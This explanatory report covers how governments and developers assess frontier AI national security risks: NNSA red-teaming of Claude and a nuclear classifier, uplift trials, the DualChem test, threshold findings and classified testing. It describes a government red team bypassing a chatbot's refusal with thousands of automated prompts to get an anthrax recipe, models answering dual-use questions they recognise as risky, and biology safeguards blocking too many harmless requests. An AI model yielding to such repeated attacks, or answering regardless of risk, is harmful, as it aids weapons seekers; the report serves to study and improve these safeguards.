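# Using national security expertise and confidential disclosure to assess the risks of frontier AI

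## The people, institutions and terms involved

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and some of the risks they pose affect national security. A model might give serious help with a nuclear, radiological, biological, chemical or cyber attack, or might itself threaten systems that a state depends on. The British government set up an institute to study such risks in November 2023, and the US nuclear weapons agency began testing a commercial model for them in April 2024. This work is unusual because no single party has all the facts needed to do it. Governments are legally required to keep what they know about weapons and attackers secret. Companies keep much of what they know about their models private, partly to protect their business and partly because some of it would help attackers.

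A company may want to know, for example, whether its new model would help somebody build a nuclear weapon. Its staff can ask the model any questions they like, but judging the answers is harder. A confident paragraph on weapon design might be nonsense, undergraduate physics, or something that took a state programme years to learn. The people who can tell which it is work for governments and are not allowed to explain, and the company's staff are not allowed to see the facts they would need to judge the answers themselves.

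In 2024, Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, let the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, "red team" Claude 3 Sonnet and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Red teaming means playing the attacker and trying to get dangerous answers out of a model. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

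NNSA staff continued this work for a year before they and Anthropic began to build a defence together, according to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*. NNSA wrote a list of risk indicators, which are signs that separate a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that Anthropic's team could read, without handing over its secrets. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email. Because Anthropic also had to protect its users' data, the two tested the classifier on hundreds of invented prompts, which revealed neither that data nor NNSA's secrets.

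The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the invented prompts were harmful, a far higher share than in real traffic. Only the remaining quarter could test for false alarms. In live use, the classifier raised false alarms when people asked Claude about nuclear news from the Middle East. To clear them, Anthropic needed a further step that reviews several flagged conversations together. Anthropic reports that the classifier works well in live use but gives no rates. It also does not report what NNSA's red team concluded about Claude itself, which the work originally set out to assess.

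### Terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and its *developer* is the company that trains it and decides on its release. Definitions of a frontier model vary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper that argues for independent checks on AI companies, includes any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best. The definition that companies accepted at a summit in Seoul in 2024 covers only systems that match or exceed the most advanced models. A model six months behind the leaders therefore meets the first definition but arguably not the second.

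In this field, *national security risk* has a narrow meaning. It is the risk that an AI model will seriously help with the kinds of attack listed above, or will directly threaten systems that a state depends on. Assessing such a risk starts with a *threat model*, a stated account of who could cause which harm, by what steps, and where an AI model would help them. A usable threat model would name a kind of group, describe what it has and what it lacks, and mark the steps at which its members would be likely to turn to an AI model. A tester can then turn those steps into questions. A statement such as "AI could help terrorists get the bomb" is too vague for this purpose.

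*Uplift* is how much more a person achieves with a model than with the other means they already have, so a model that only repeats information they already have gives no uplift. If 10 in 100 attempts at some step succeed with a library and a search engine, and 14 in 100 succeed with the model as well, the uplift is four percentage points, however alarming the model's answers look.

*Safeguards* are the refusals, filters and monitoring that keep a model's dangerous abilities from users. Developers treat them separately from the security of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because somebody who steals the weights can run the model without filters or monitoring. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares twelve companies' policies, lists safeguards and weight security as distinct components.

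A test result is hard to interpret without knowing whether the safeguards were on, because a test with them off measures what the model can do, while a test with them on measures what a determined user can get from it. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a test with safeguards on, in which a government red team in London asked a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, the team used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe. This is good evidence that the safeguards were weak, but not yet evidence of uplift, which depends on whether the recipe was correct and better than what the same person could have found elsewhere.

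*Classified information is* information that a government restricts by law to people who hold a security clearance and need the information for their work. A *security clearance* is the government's finding that a person may be trusted with such information up to a given level. In the United States, "top secret" is the highest of the three general levels. To see particular information, the holder must also have a *need to know*, meaning that their job requires it. An analyst with a top secret clearance for work on foreign hackers is therefore not entitled to see warhead designs.

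Under the two rules, a developer may obtain clearances for a few employees, who then learn something alarming that they cannot repeat to the colleagues who decide on the release.

*Redaction* is the removal of passages from a document before it goes to a wider readership. Brundage and colleagues propose that an auditor's full report go to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. NNSA instead wrote its list of indicators from the start for readers without access to classified information, which tends to produce a more usable document than heavy redaction does.

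### Tests, evaluations and audits

People use the terms "developer test" and "government evaluation" loosely, but the difference affects how far to trust a result. In a developer test, a company's staff examine its own model. They know the model better than anyone and can examine any part of it, but their employer wants to release it. In a government evaluation, such as NNSA's red teaming of Claude, a public body does the testing, sometimes with secret knowledge that the developer lacks.

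An *audit* is broader than either. In frontier AI auditing, as Brundage and colleagues define it, an outside party with deep and secure access to non-public information verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. An audit therefore covers the company as well as the model. An auditor looking at the nuclear classifier would want to know how much of Claude's traffic it monitors, who reads the flagged conversations, what happens to the users involved, and whether Anthropic's published figures match its records, none of which can be learned by questioning the model.

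### The institutions

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and in autumn 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though its current agreements with developers use the name CAISI. NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives its remit as leading "unclassified evaluations" of abilities that may threaten national security. Its agreements also support testing in classified environments, and developers often give it models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

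CAISI also chairs a taskforce of agencies that hold classified information. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy, with ten of its national laboratories, among the founding members. CAISI therefore seems to get classified knowledge mainly through other agencies' experts.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the British government's AI testing body. It moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, under changes announced in July 2026. It has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the wider national security community, and says these partnerships give it insight into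 existing threats.

It is less clear how much UK AISI sees of the developers' secrets. It tests models before release and says it has privileged access to companies' "development approaches". Yet The New York Times reported that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. Both could be true if the access consists of conversations rather than records. UK AISI has no regulatory power, so it sees only what companies agree to show it.

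The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which tested Claude, maintains the US nuclear stockpile and works to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. Its cleared staff can see weapon design information that an AI developer's staff ordinarily cannot. They did not see Anthropic users' conversations, which stayed with the company.

The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign electronic intelligence and protects sensitive government networks, so its secrets concern who breaks into computer systems and how. Under Executive Order 14409, it also determines which models pass a classified threshold of cyber ability and so become "covered frontier models".

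METR is a non-profit research organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own. It also reviews some developers' risk reports, in which developers argue how dangerous they think their models are and why. As a private body, METR has no standing right to classified information. It sees a developer's confidential material when the developer agrees.

### Who holds what

Developers hold the model weights, the logs of users' questions and the model's answers, and the details of the safeguards. They also hold some threat intelligence of their own. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of Microsoft and OpenAI, which monitor attack activity together. CSET also points out that the US government understood many earlier technologies from within because it funded and helped to develop them, whereas private companies now hold the critical information about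 what frontier models can do.

Governments hold intelligence about attackers and knowledge of weapons. Some of this is already in a form that suits model testing, since CAISI and the national laboratories have worked on evaluations that use classified datasets to gauge chemical and biological risk. But an agency will refuse to share intelligence that would reveal its source or the method that produced it, even if the content is harmless in itself and would be useful to the developer.

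Auditors are independent, but they start with neither kind of secret and often lack clearances. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers usually grant access to non-public material through one-off contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessment. They add that companies already withhold details of their chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threat models from publication to avoid helping attackers. With good access to the nuclear classifier, an auditor could establish that it exists, runs and catches what Anthropic claims it catches. Someone with a clearance would have to judge whether NNSA's indicators are the right ones.

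Government evaluators can hold both kinds of secret, but Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from political as well as commercial influence, and a government body can struggle with that. CAISI's official remit includes guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation, which can conflict with testing American models impartially. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, 2026). According to the same report, CAISI had $10 million a year and no permanent head, and had stopped publishing its research. This doesn't prove that anyone has altered a finding, but it makes CAISI's independence harder to assume.

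### The Seoul commitments

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese firm Zhipu.ai. These voluntary commitments were an early international statement that companies should show governments what they cannot show the public. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

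Commitment VII of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), quoted here from AGORA's copy, covers both public transparency and confidential disclosure. Companies promise to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the other commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". In those cases, they should still give the fuller details in confidence to "trusted actors", such as their home government or a body it has appointed, "as appropriate".

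Under the commitments, companies *will* be transparent in public but only *should* share information in confidence, and the phrase "as appropriate" leaves them to decide when. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, which is the United States for Anthropic and OpenAI and China for Zhipu.ai. UK AISI can therefore receive an American company's secrets only as some other "trusted actor", a term the commitments do not define. An auditor could qualify in the same way. The commitments do not list what to share, set a deadline, or require the recipient to protect the information or act on it.

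Other commitments involve governments earlier. Companies should define their thresholds for intolerable risk with input from trusted actors, including home governments as appropriate, and should consider the results of outside evaluations. They will also explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, pairs commitment VII with the promise to assess risks before and during training where appropriate. Together, these suggest that confidential sharing could begin well before a model is finished, although the text does not require it.

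Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, later included its own version in its Frontier Safety Framework, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) quotes. If the company finds that a model has reached one of its critical capability levels and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", it will "aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" where that helps safety. This is much narrower than commitment VII, which applies whether or not a risk is under control. Under DeepMind's wording, a developer that judges its own safeguards sufficient would have nothing to report, even though this is the judgement that a government with secret knowledge of the threat is best placed to check.

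## Why national security risks are hard to assess in public

Three obstacles keep anyone from fully assessing the national security risks of frontier AI in public. A developer may not know which steps of an attack real attackers get stuck on, and so can't tell which of its test results matter. Publishing the evidence (the prompts, the model's answers and the steps at which it failed) may help an attacker. A published test can also enter the training data of later models, and a high score may then show only that a model was trained on the answers.

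Publishing more does not fix a developer's lack of knowledge about attackers, because the law often bars the people who have that knowledge from sharing it. Publishing more also makes the other two problems worse. Even so, much of the assessment can be done in public, and a recent laboratory trial gives a fair idea of how much.

### What a public trial can settle

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with the laboratory work of making a virus. They gave 153 people eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. None of the participants had more than two weeks of prior hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, with the safety classifiers off, and the other 76 to use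 the internet alone.

The tasks modelled "reverse genetics", which means building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The core steps were keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, and producing a virus. For safety, the virus was one that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

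Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). One more success among the model users would have made the rates practically equal, so we can't tell from these counts whether models help or hinder. Hong and colleagues planned the trial on assumptions that imply about 14 successes without models and 31 with them. They calculate that with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

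To get a more precise estimate, the researchers afterwards pooled all five tasks (the core three, plus handling small volumes of liquid and measuring RNA) in one statistical model. They estimated that beginners were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task with AI models as with the internet alone, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 in 100 beginners succeed with the internet alone, the best estimate with AI models is 28 in 100, but anything from 15 to 52 would be compatible with the data.

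Other results suggest modest help. In the cell culture task, 53 of the 77 model users succeeded, compared with 42 of the 76 people without models. Model users were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the DNA task, however, the models often proposed wrong sequences and materials, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial therefore makes a very large effect unlikely for beginners like these, using those models in a laboratory someone else has equipped. This result is useful because people had argued about the question mostly from theory. But the models are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their estimate as a worst case.

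The trial did not test several things an attacker would have to deal with. The researchers supplied the materials and the laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one project. Someone who has studied real groups might know that most of them fail to get the materials, in which case help with cell culture hardly matters. Or they might know of groups that include a trained biologist, in which case a trial of beginners is the wrong test. They might also interpret the results differently. Nine of the 153 beginners completed the core sequence within eight weeks, four in one arm of the trial and five in the other. Whether that is reassuring depends much more on how many people would try, and what they would still have to do, than on the difference between the arms.

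*LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks*, a computer-based study from Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, had more worrying results. Beginners with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87) on eight sets of problems relevant to biological weapons. Both results may be right, because models could help a lot with planning and little with work done by hand. Which result matters more for security depends on where attackers get stuck, which neither study was designed to measure.

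### Evidence that helps an attacker

Publishing a full account of a dangerous-capability test could help someone cause harm. The account may include prompts that got past the model's refusals, which will probably work for other people too, and correct answers, which are themselves dangerous information. Wrong answers can also be risky to publish, because experts usually mark them, and their notes on the model's mistakes provide the help that beginners lack.

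Reporting which steps a model fails can also help an attacker. Hong and colleagues could safely report that models struggled with DNA assembly, a routine laboratory skill. But if a developer reported that its model handled every step but one for a named pathogen, an attacker would learn which step to take to a human expert.

In an older case from chemistry that caused alarm, Fabio Urbina and colleagues used machine learning to predict new, highly toxic molecules. According to *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* (2023), their model generated 40,000 molecules in under six hours, including known nerve agents such as VX and new compounds predicted to be more toxic than VX. These were predictions, and someone would still have to make the compounds. Publishing the number of molecules alerts chemists and governments to the danger without revealing what to make, whereas publishing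 a list of them would give poisoners that information. Even publishing the number carries some risk, since a would-be attacker can learn from it that the method is worth trying.

### Tests that stop measuring

Developers train their models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web. If that text includes a test's questions and answers, a model can score well by recalling the answers, and nobody can tell from the score alone whether it did so or has the ability being tested.

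OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because of "contamination concerns", OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra still did much better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But this fix is temporary, because these flaws are also public and later models may train on them.

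Even a test that is kept secret can stop being useful once models are good enough to answer nearly everything in it. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, found that many tasks in biology tests no longer distinguish between models. A harder group of tasks still does, and models' recent gains are concentrated on these tasks, which in theory matter for real-world risk.

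Scale AI kept the questions secret for DualChem, a chemistry test it announced in October 2026 and built under an agreement with CAISI (recently renamed CAISSI). The questions are "dual-use", meaning that the same answer could help with legitimate research or a weapon. Max Fenkell, who heads Scale's policy work, told FedScoop (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*) that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so the company made sure that no model had seen these questions. The government chose chemistry, and its experts helped set the scope and the question categories.

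The test has 600 questions, and Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. *DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that the models averaged about 50% accuracy, with the best at about 67%. Scale also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who scored about 32% without a model and about 48% with one, an uplift of 16 percentage points. The laboratory trial is a reason to doubt that this uplift on test questions would carry over fully to laboratory work.

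The models often recognised that a question was dual-use and answered it anyway, and recognising a risk was only weakly linked to declining to help. Sehwag told FedScoop that she had expected models to refuse more when the risk was high and the benefit low, but that her team did not find this pattern. *CyberDualEval* (2026) reports a similar weakness in computer security. It uses 430 tasks, each of which covers analysing a flaw, showing that it is real, and building an attack on it. The paper scores how much each answer reduced the effort still needed for misuse, and finds that current models are not sensitive enough to the difference between low-risk and high-risk requests.

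A model should not decline every question it recognises as dual-use. Students and drug companies, for instance, have ordinary reasons to ask how to synthesise a protein, which is one of Sehwag's examples. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because they stopped too many harmless requests, but continued to block dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. DualChem finds that the models' answers do not follow the size of the risk, which is a more serious fault than answering too often.

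Because DualChem's questions are secret, an outside reader can't check whether its answers are right or whether the questions resemble anything an attacker would need to know. Chemists wrote the questions, and chemists don't necessarily know how people have tried to make chemical weapons. The models' ratings of how dangerous a question was agreed only weakly with the experts' ratings, and outsiders can't judge whose ratings were better without seeing the questions. Scale also has a commercial interest, since it hopes to build more such tests for the government.

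### What outsiders can check in two threshold findings

Developers publish the capability levels, called thresholds, at which their own policies require stronger safeguards. Two findings from September 2026 differ in how much of their reasoning the public can inspect.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1, its threshold for help with making known chemical and biological weapons, but finds that it has not reached CB-2, which concerns new ones. Anthropic bases the CB-2 finding on a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, which it had already judged to fall short of that threshold because of certain weaknesses. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and did not improve on several of those weaknesses.

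Readers can check this reasoning without access to confidential information. The conclusion is at most as certain as Anthropic's judgement on Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic held with some uncertainty. It also refers to "several" of the weaknesses, not all of them, so readers would need to know whether the remaining ones are enough. The threshold can change too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for new weapons among the changes since the previous report, so anyone comparing findings over time has to check that the findings use the same definition.

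*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review of the public evidence posted on the forum LessWrong, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2. But the reviewers note that the finding relies heavily on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, three of whom assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. They also question an automated test that gave people two to three hours for a design problem and gave the model a budget of one million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). They estimate that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. More computing might have raised the model's score.

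These criticisms are useful, and the reviewers needed no dangerous information to make them. They could not tell whether the experts asked the right questions, or whether the weaknesses would stop a well-resourced team. They also objected that no outside body had checked the chemical and biological findings. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) lists METR and a firm called Frontier Design as outside testers of the model, but that alone does not establish that either looked at weapons.

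OpenAI concluded that Astra meets the "Critical" threshold for cyber ability, the first of its models to do so. Under OpenAI's policy, a model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

The perfect score on ExploitBench bears only indirectly on that wording, because the test uses known flaws and the first condition concerns unknown ones. The work that OpenAI's experts led is more relevant. In it, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. It also went from an ordinary account to full control of a well-defended operating system. These results are impressive, but one browser and one operating system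 are not obviously "many" systems. It is also unclear from OpenAI's announcement how much the experts guided the model.

Few outsiders could repeat the tests, because the published results reflect a restricted form of access called Daybreak Blue. But some of the evidence should become easier to check with time. In the test on recent V8 flaws, Astra found and used two unreported flaws, which OpenAI was disclosing to the software's maintainers. Once the maintainers have fixed the flaws and published the details, other researchers can confirm that they were real and serious. The experts' notes on Opus 5.5 and chemical weapons are unlikely to become checkable in a similar way.

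The two findings also require different evidence. One working attack shows that a model can build it, but even many poor answers don't rule out that a better prompt would have produced a good one. A finding that a model falls below a threshold therefore needs more outside scrutiny, particularly because it lets the developer avoid extra safeguards. Developers may also gain from a finding that a model reaches the threshold, since they can sell strong cyber ability, but OpenAI reports that it delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections.

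### The argument over secrecy

Philosophers and biosecurity researchers use the term *information hazard* for harm that can come from spreading true information. The basic argument for secrecy is that a developer can later release harmless information it withheld, but cannot withdraw dangerous information it published. The developer is also badly placed to judge which details are dangerous. A detail that its staff consider trivial may be the one thing a particular group was missing, and officials who know this may be unable to warn the developer without confirming that the detail matters.

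But secrecy also hides errors. The reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 evidence could question the token budget only because Anthropic had published it. Without the laboratory trial, the public debate would rest on computer-based tests, which seem to exaggerate what beginners can do by hand. Companies may also find secrecy convenient. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, a blog post on an earlier Anthropic model, thezvi complains that Google and Anthropic both describe tests as instructive and then withhold the results, although he credits Anthropic with publishing far more.

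Openness also helps defenders. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber abilities in Astra. It published this the day after reaching that conclusion because it thought the public and security specialists should know. Such a warning gives people who run important systems some time to prepare, while giving attackers very little information.

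How much defenders gain from published details depends on the field. A software company can often fix a flaw within weeks of learning about it, and its customers can then install the fix. Nobody can fix human biology like this, and developing a vaccine or stockpiling antidotes takes much longer. So the case for publishing details is fairly strong for software flaws once a fix is available, and weak for chemical and biological weapons.

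The two sides disagree less than it seems, because finding errors in an assessment and planning an attack mostly require different material. People looking for errors need the definitions, numbers, budgets and methods, while attackers need content such as the prompts, answers and corrections. A developer can often publish the methodological details and withhold the content. This is harder when the error is in the content itself, for instance when the experts asked about a step that no real attacker would find difficult. Publishing the methods would not reveal that error, so somebody with the right knowledge has to see the questions.

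### Sorting the evidence

An assessor can sort evidence by asking the questions below in order. They start with the strictest class because mistakes there are the hardest to undo. This working procedure is not an official standard.

| Question | If yes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Does the item contain classified information, or let a reader work some out? | Handle as classified | The weapons knowledge behind NNSA's list of risk indicators |
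| Would the bare result help an attacker, even in one sentence? | Share confidentially | A software flaw that nobody has fixed yet |
| Is the result safe, while the material behind it would help an attacker or spoil the test? | Publish in summary | DualChem's scores without its questions |
| Is the answer to all of these no? | Publish | The design and head counts of the laboratory trial |

The assessor should sort each item separately, since a single test usually produces items of several classes. Suppose a model answers 200 questions about growing a pathogen and experts mark 60 answers correct. The developer can publish the marking rules and the model's budget in full. It can summarise the result as 60 of 200, along with the number of experts and how often they disagreed. The summary should leave out the questions and answers, but an auditor or a government evaluator should see them so that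 someone can check the result. If the correct answers cluster at one step where attackers usually fail, naming that step would help an attacker, so this result should go only to confidential readers. If a government expert recognises that an answer matches secret work, the answer may be classified even though a commercial model wrote it.

Assessors can disclose too much or too little. They may separately clear ten items that together amount to instructions, so someone should read everything marked for publication as one document. A summary that calls results "reassuring" without giving a number or a comparison is a sign that they have withheld too much. Embarrassment does not justify withholding anything. Commercial sensitivity may, but the developer should label it as such so that readers do not mistake a trade secret for a danger to the public. Assessors should also set a date to review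 how they classified each item, because an item can move to a more open class once somebody has fixed the flaw or retired the test.

It also matters who decides what can be published. For the laboratory trial, an advisory board with experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the ethical risks of publishing and authorised publication. Hong and colleagues disclose that the board included representatives of two funders, one of which was the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body. A board like this is better than leaving the decision to the researchers or to the developer whose model they tested, but a board whose members had no stake in the result would be better still.

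Even a good board may be unable to tell whether material is classified, because its members may lack the clearance to know what is secret. If a developer learns this only after the report is written, the material will already be on ordinary computers and in many people's inboxes. Before testing starts, the developer should therefore agree with a government agency on who will review items that might be classified, how to send them, and who must stop reading them in the meantime.

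## Bringing government threat knowledge into a developer's risk assessment

A developer that has found an agency willing to review sensitive material can also ask it to help with the risk assessment. The agency's knowledge can inform the assessment in five ways: advice from former officials, threat briefings, joint threat modelling, company staff with security clearances, and classified tests at government laboratories. Each draws on more secret knowledge than the one before, but the developer does not always see more of it. In a classified test, the developer gives the model to people who hold the secret knowledge and receives only their conclusion.

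### Advice, briefings and information sharing

The cheapest way for a developer to learn how governments think about threats is to hire or consult people who used to work for one. Elizabeth Kelly, who led the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden, has since joined Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. Others might sit on a company advisory board that meets a few times a year. Former officials must keep the secrets they learned in office, so they can offer judgement but few new facts. A retired weapons analyst might read a test plan and use public cases to advise the developer to focus less on weapon recipes and more on how people obtain materials.

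This advice costs little more than the advisers' fees, but it can fail without anyone noticing. The advisers' knowledge dates from their last day in office. When an adviser gives a vague answer, the developer can't tell whether she isn't allowed to say more or doesn't know more. Titles can also mislead, since somebody who ran a testing institute may know a lot about AI evaluation but very little about nerve agents. A company may also want former officials mainly because they help it win government contracts. An outsider who wants to know whether an advisory board influenced an assessment should ask which tests the company added or dropped on the board's advice.

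In a threat briefing, serving officials tell a company what attackers are doing now. CSET argues that US agencies should give AI companies more of these briefings, partly because foreign governments may try to steal the companies' model weights. When the intelligence is too sensitive to share, CSET suggests that agencies share what they have learned from running their own secure facilities. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which the US government's cybersecurity agency announced in 2021, has already held exercises in which participants talk through an imagined AI incident.

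A briefing takes only a few hours of staff time, but a developer often can't turn it into a test. Officials remove the details that would identify a source, and a tester may need those details, such as which tool a group used or at what step it gave up. A developer can't design a test from a statement like "criminal groups are interested in AI", even if it is true. Briefings may also concern attacks on the company, whereas a risk assessment covers what attackers could do with the company's model.

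An agency that briefs companies one at a time has to repeat itself, and it will probably start with the largest. Other industries deal with this through an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), where companies pool reports of attacks and exchange warnings with the government. In 2024, a bipartisan group of US senators led by Chuck Schumer said an ISAC for AI might be appropriate. CSET treats an ISAC as the more ambitious option. The Frontier Model Forum could more simply act as a contact point between its members and the security agencies.

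An ISAC would suit cyber threats better than weapons, for which it looks like a poor substitute for a direct partnership. It can circulate a malicious file or a hostile network address within minutes, and the warning soon loses its sensitivity. Knowledge about nuclear or biological weapons can stay dangerous for decades, and an agency will tell a group of competitors less than it would tell one company it trusts. Companies would probably hold back too, because reporting that someone misused their model is embarrassing.

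### Joint threat modelling and cleared staff

In joint threat modelling, officials and the developer's staff write the threat model together. The staff know what the AI model can do and how users have tried to misuse it, and the officials know where real groups have failed. They break an attack into steps, and the officials mark which steps deserve testing, without having to explain why. Government experts did something similar when they helped set the scope and question categories of the DualChem chemistry test.

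The developer learns where to focus its effort, which is valuable when it could test a model on thousands of tasks. The main drawback is that this takes time from specialists, who are few and have other work. But if officials mark one step out of twenty, they also reveal which one matters, so they may mark some unimportant steps as well, or leave out the sensitive one. The developer can't tell whether officials left a step unmarked because it is too secret or because it is trivial, so it should not treat unmarked steps as safe. If the finished threat model contains only what a good textbook would, the officials have probably withheld information.

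Cleared employees can read the intelligence itself, so they may learn more than anyone else in the company. Getting a clearance is slow because a government body has to sponsor it and investigate the person's background. US clearances normally go only to citizens. The company also needs an approved secure room where staff can read and store documents.

Cleared employees can't repeat what they learn, which makes it hard for the developer to act on it. If a cleared biologist asks her colleagues to rerun a test, they can't check her reasons, so they may wrongly overrule her or wrongly defer to her. To reduce this problem, the developer can seek a clearance for someone with authority over the release. It can also agree with the agency beforehand on a few sentences that cleared staff may say to anyone, such as "test this ability again" or "do not release the model without stronger safeguards".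 Even then, the government can withdraw a clearance, which gives cleared staff a reason not to contradict the agency.

### Classified tests and the Commerce–Energy memorandum

A national laboratory can avoid some of these difficulties by testing the model itself. Its staff ask questions that the developer never sees, compare the answers with classified knowledge, and report a conclusion that may be as short as a sentence.

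NNSA is the main US tester of AI models for nuclear weapons risk. In October 2024, the White House directed it to lead the government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024). The Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), which officials had finished signing two months earlier, sets out how Energy and Commerce would share such work. It covers NNSA and CAISI, which then had a different name.

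| Threat | Energy's part | Commerce's part |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | Leads unclassified and classified evaluations | Not named |
| Chemical and biological | Performs unclassified and classified evaluations | Leads unclassified evaluations |
| Cyber, autonomy and loss of control | Not named | Leads unclassified evaluations |

Commerce also leads both departments' negotiations with AI companies for access to their models. Energy intends to "read in" (formally brief on a secret matter) Commerce staff who have clearances and a need to know. This provision covers classified "outcomes and conclusions", so even the tester's government colleagues may get the result without the material behind it. When the departments announced the agreement, they named classified chemical and biological evaluations as a key focus, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE and Commerce Department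 Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024). CAISI's interagency taskforce, TRAINS, followed in November 2024.

The agreement is easy to abandon. It creates no legal obligations and provides no money, either department can leave with 30 days' notice, and it expires in August 2029 unless they renew it. It allows for communication with industry but sets no procedure or deadline for telling a developer about a classified finding on its own model. A developer therefore has to negotiate this itself before handing over the model. More companies now face this problem because CAISI's newer agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also lead to tests in classified environments, as Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports.

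Classified tests need secure computers as well as cleared people. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure* describes NNSA's AI infrastructure as too limited to evaluate models quickly for nuclear threats. The fund, which pays for government computing, is putting $28.4 million into three NNSA projects, one of which should fix this. The other two concern wildfires and radiological emergencies, and the fund does not give the amount for each project. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo proposing a much larger CAISI, estimates that the larger center would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. Its secure computing cluster could be small, perhaps 128 to 512 advanced chips, but would have to withstand attacks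 by foreign states. Until the cluster is ready, the memo suggests, CAISI could use classified computers at Department of Energy laboratories.

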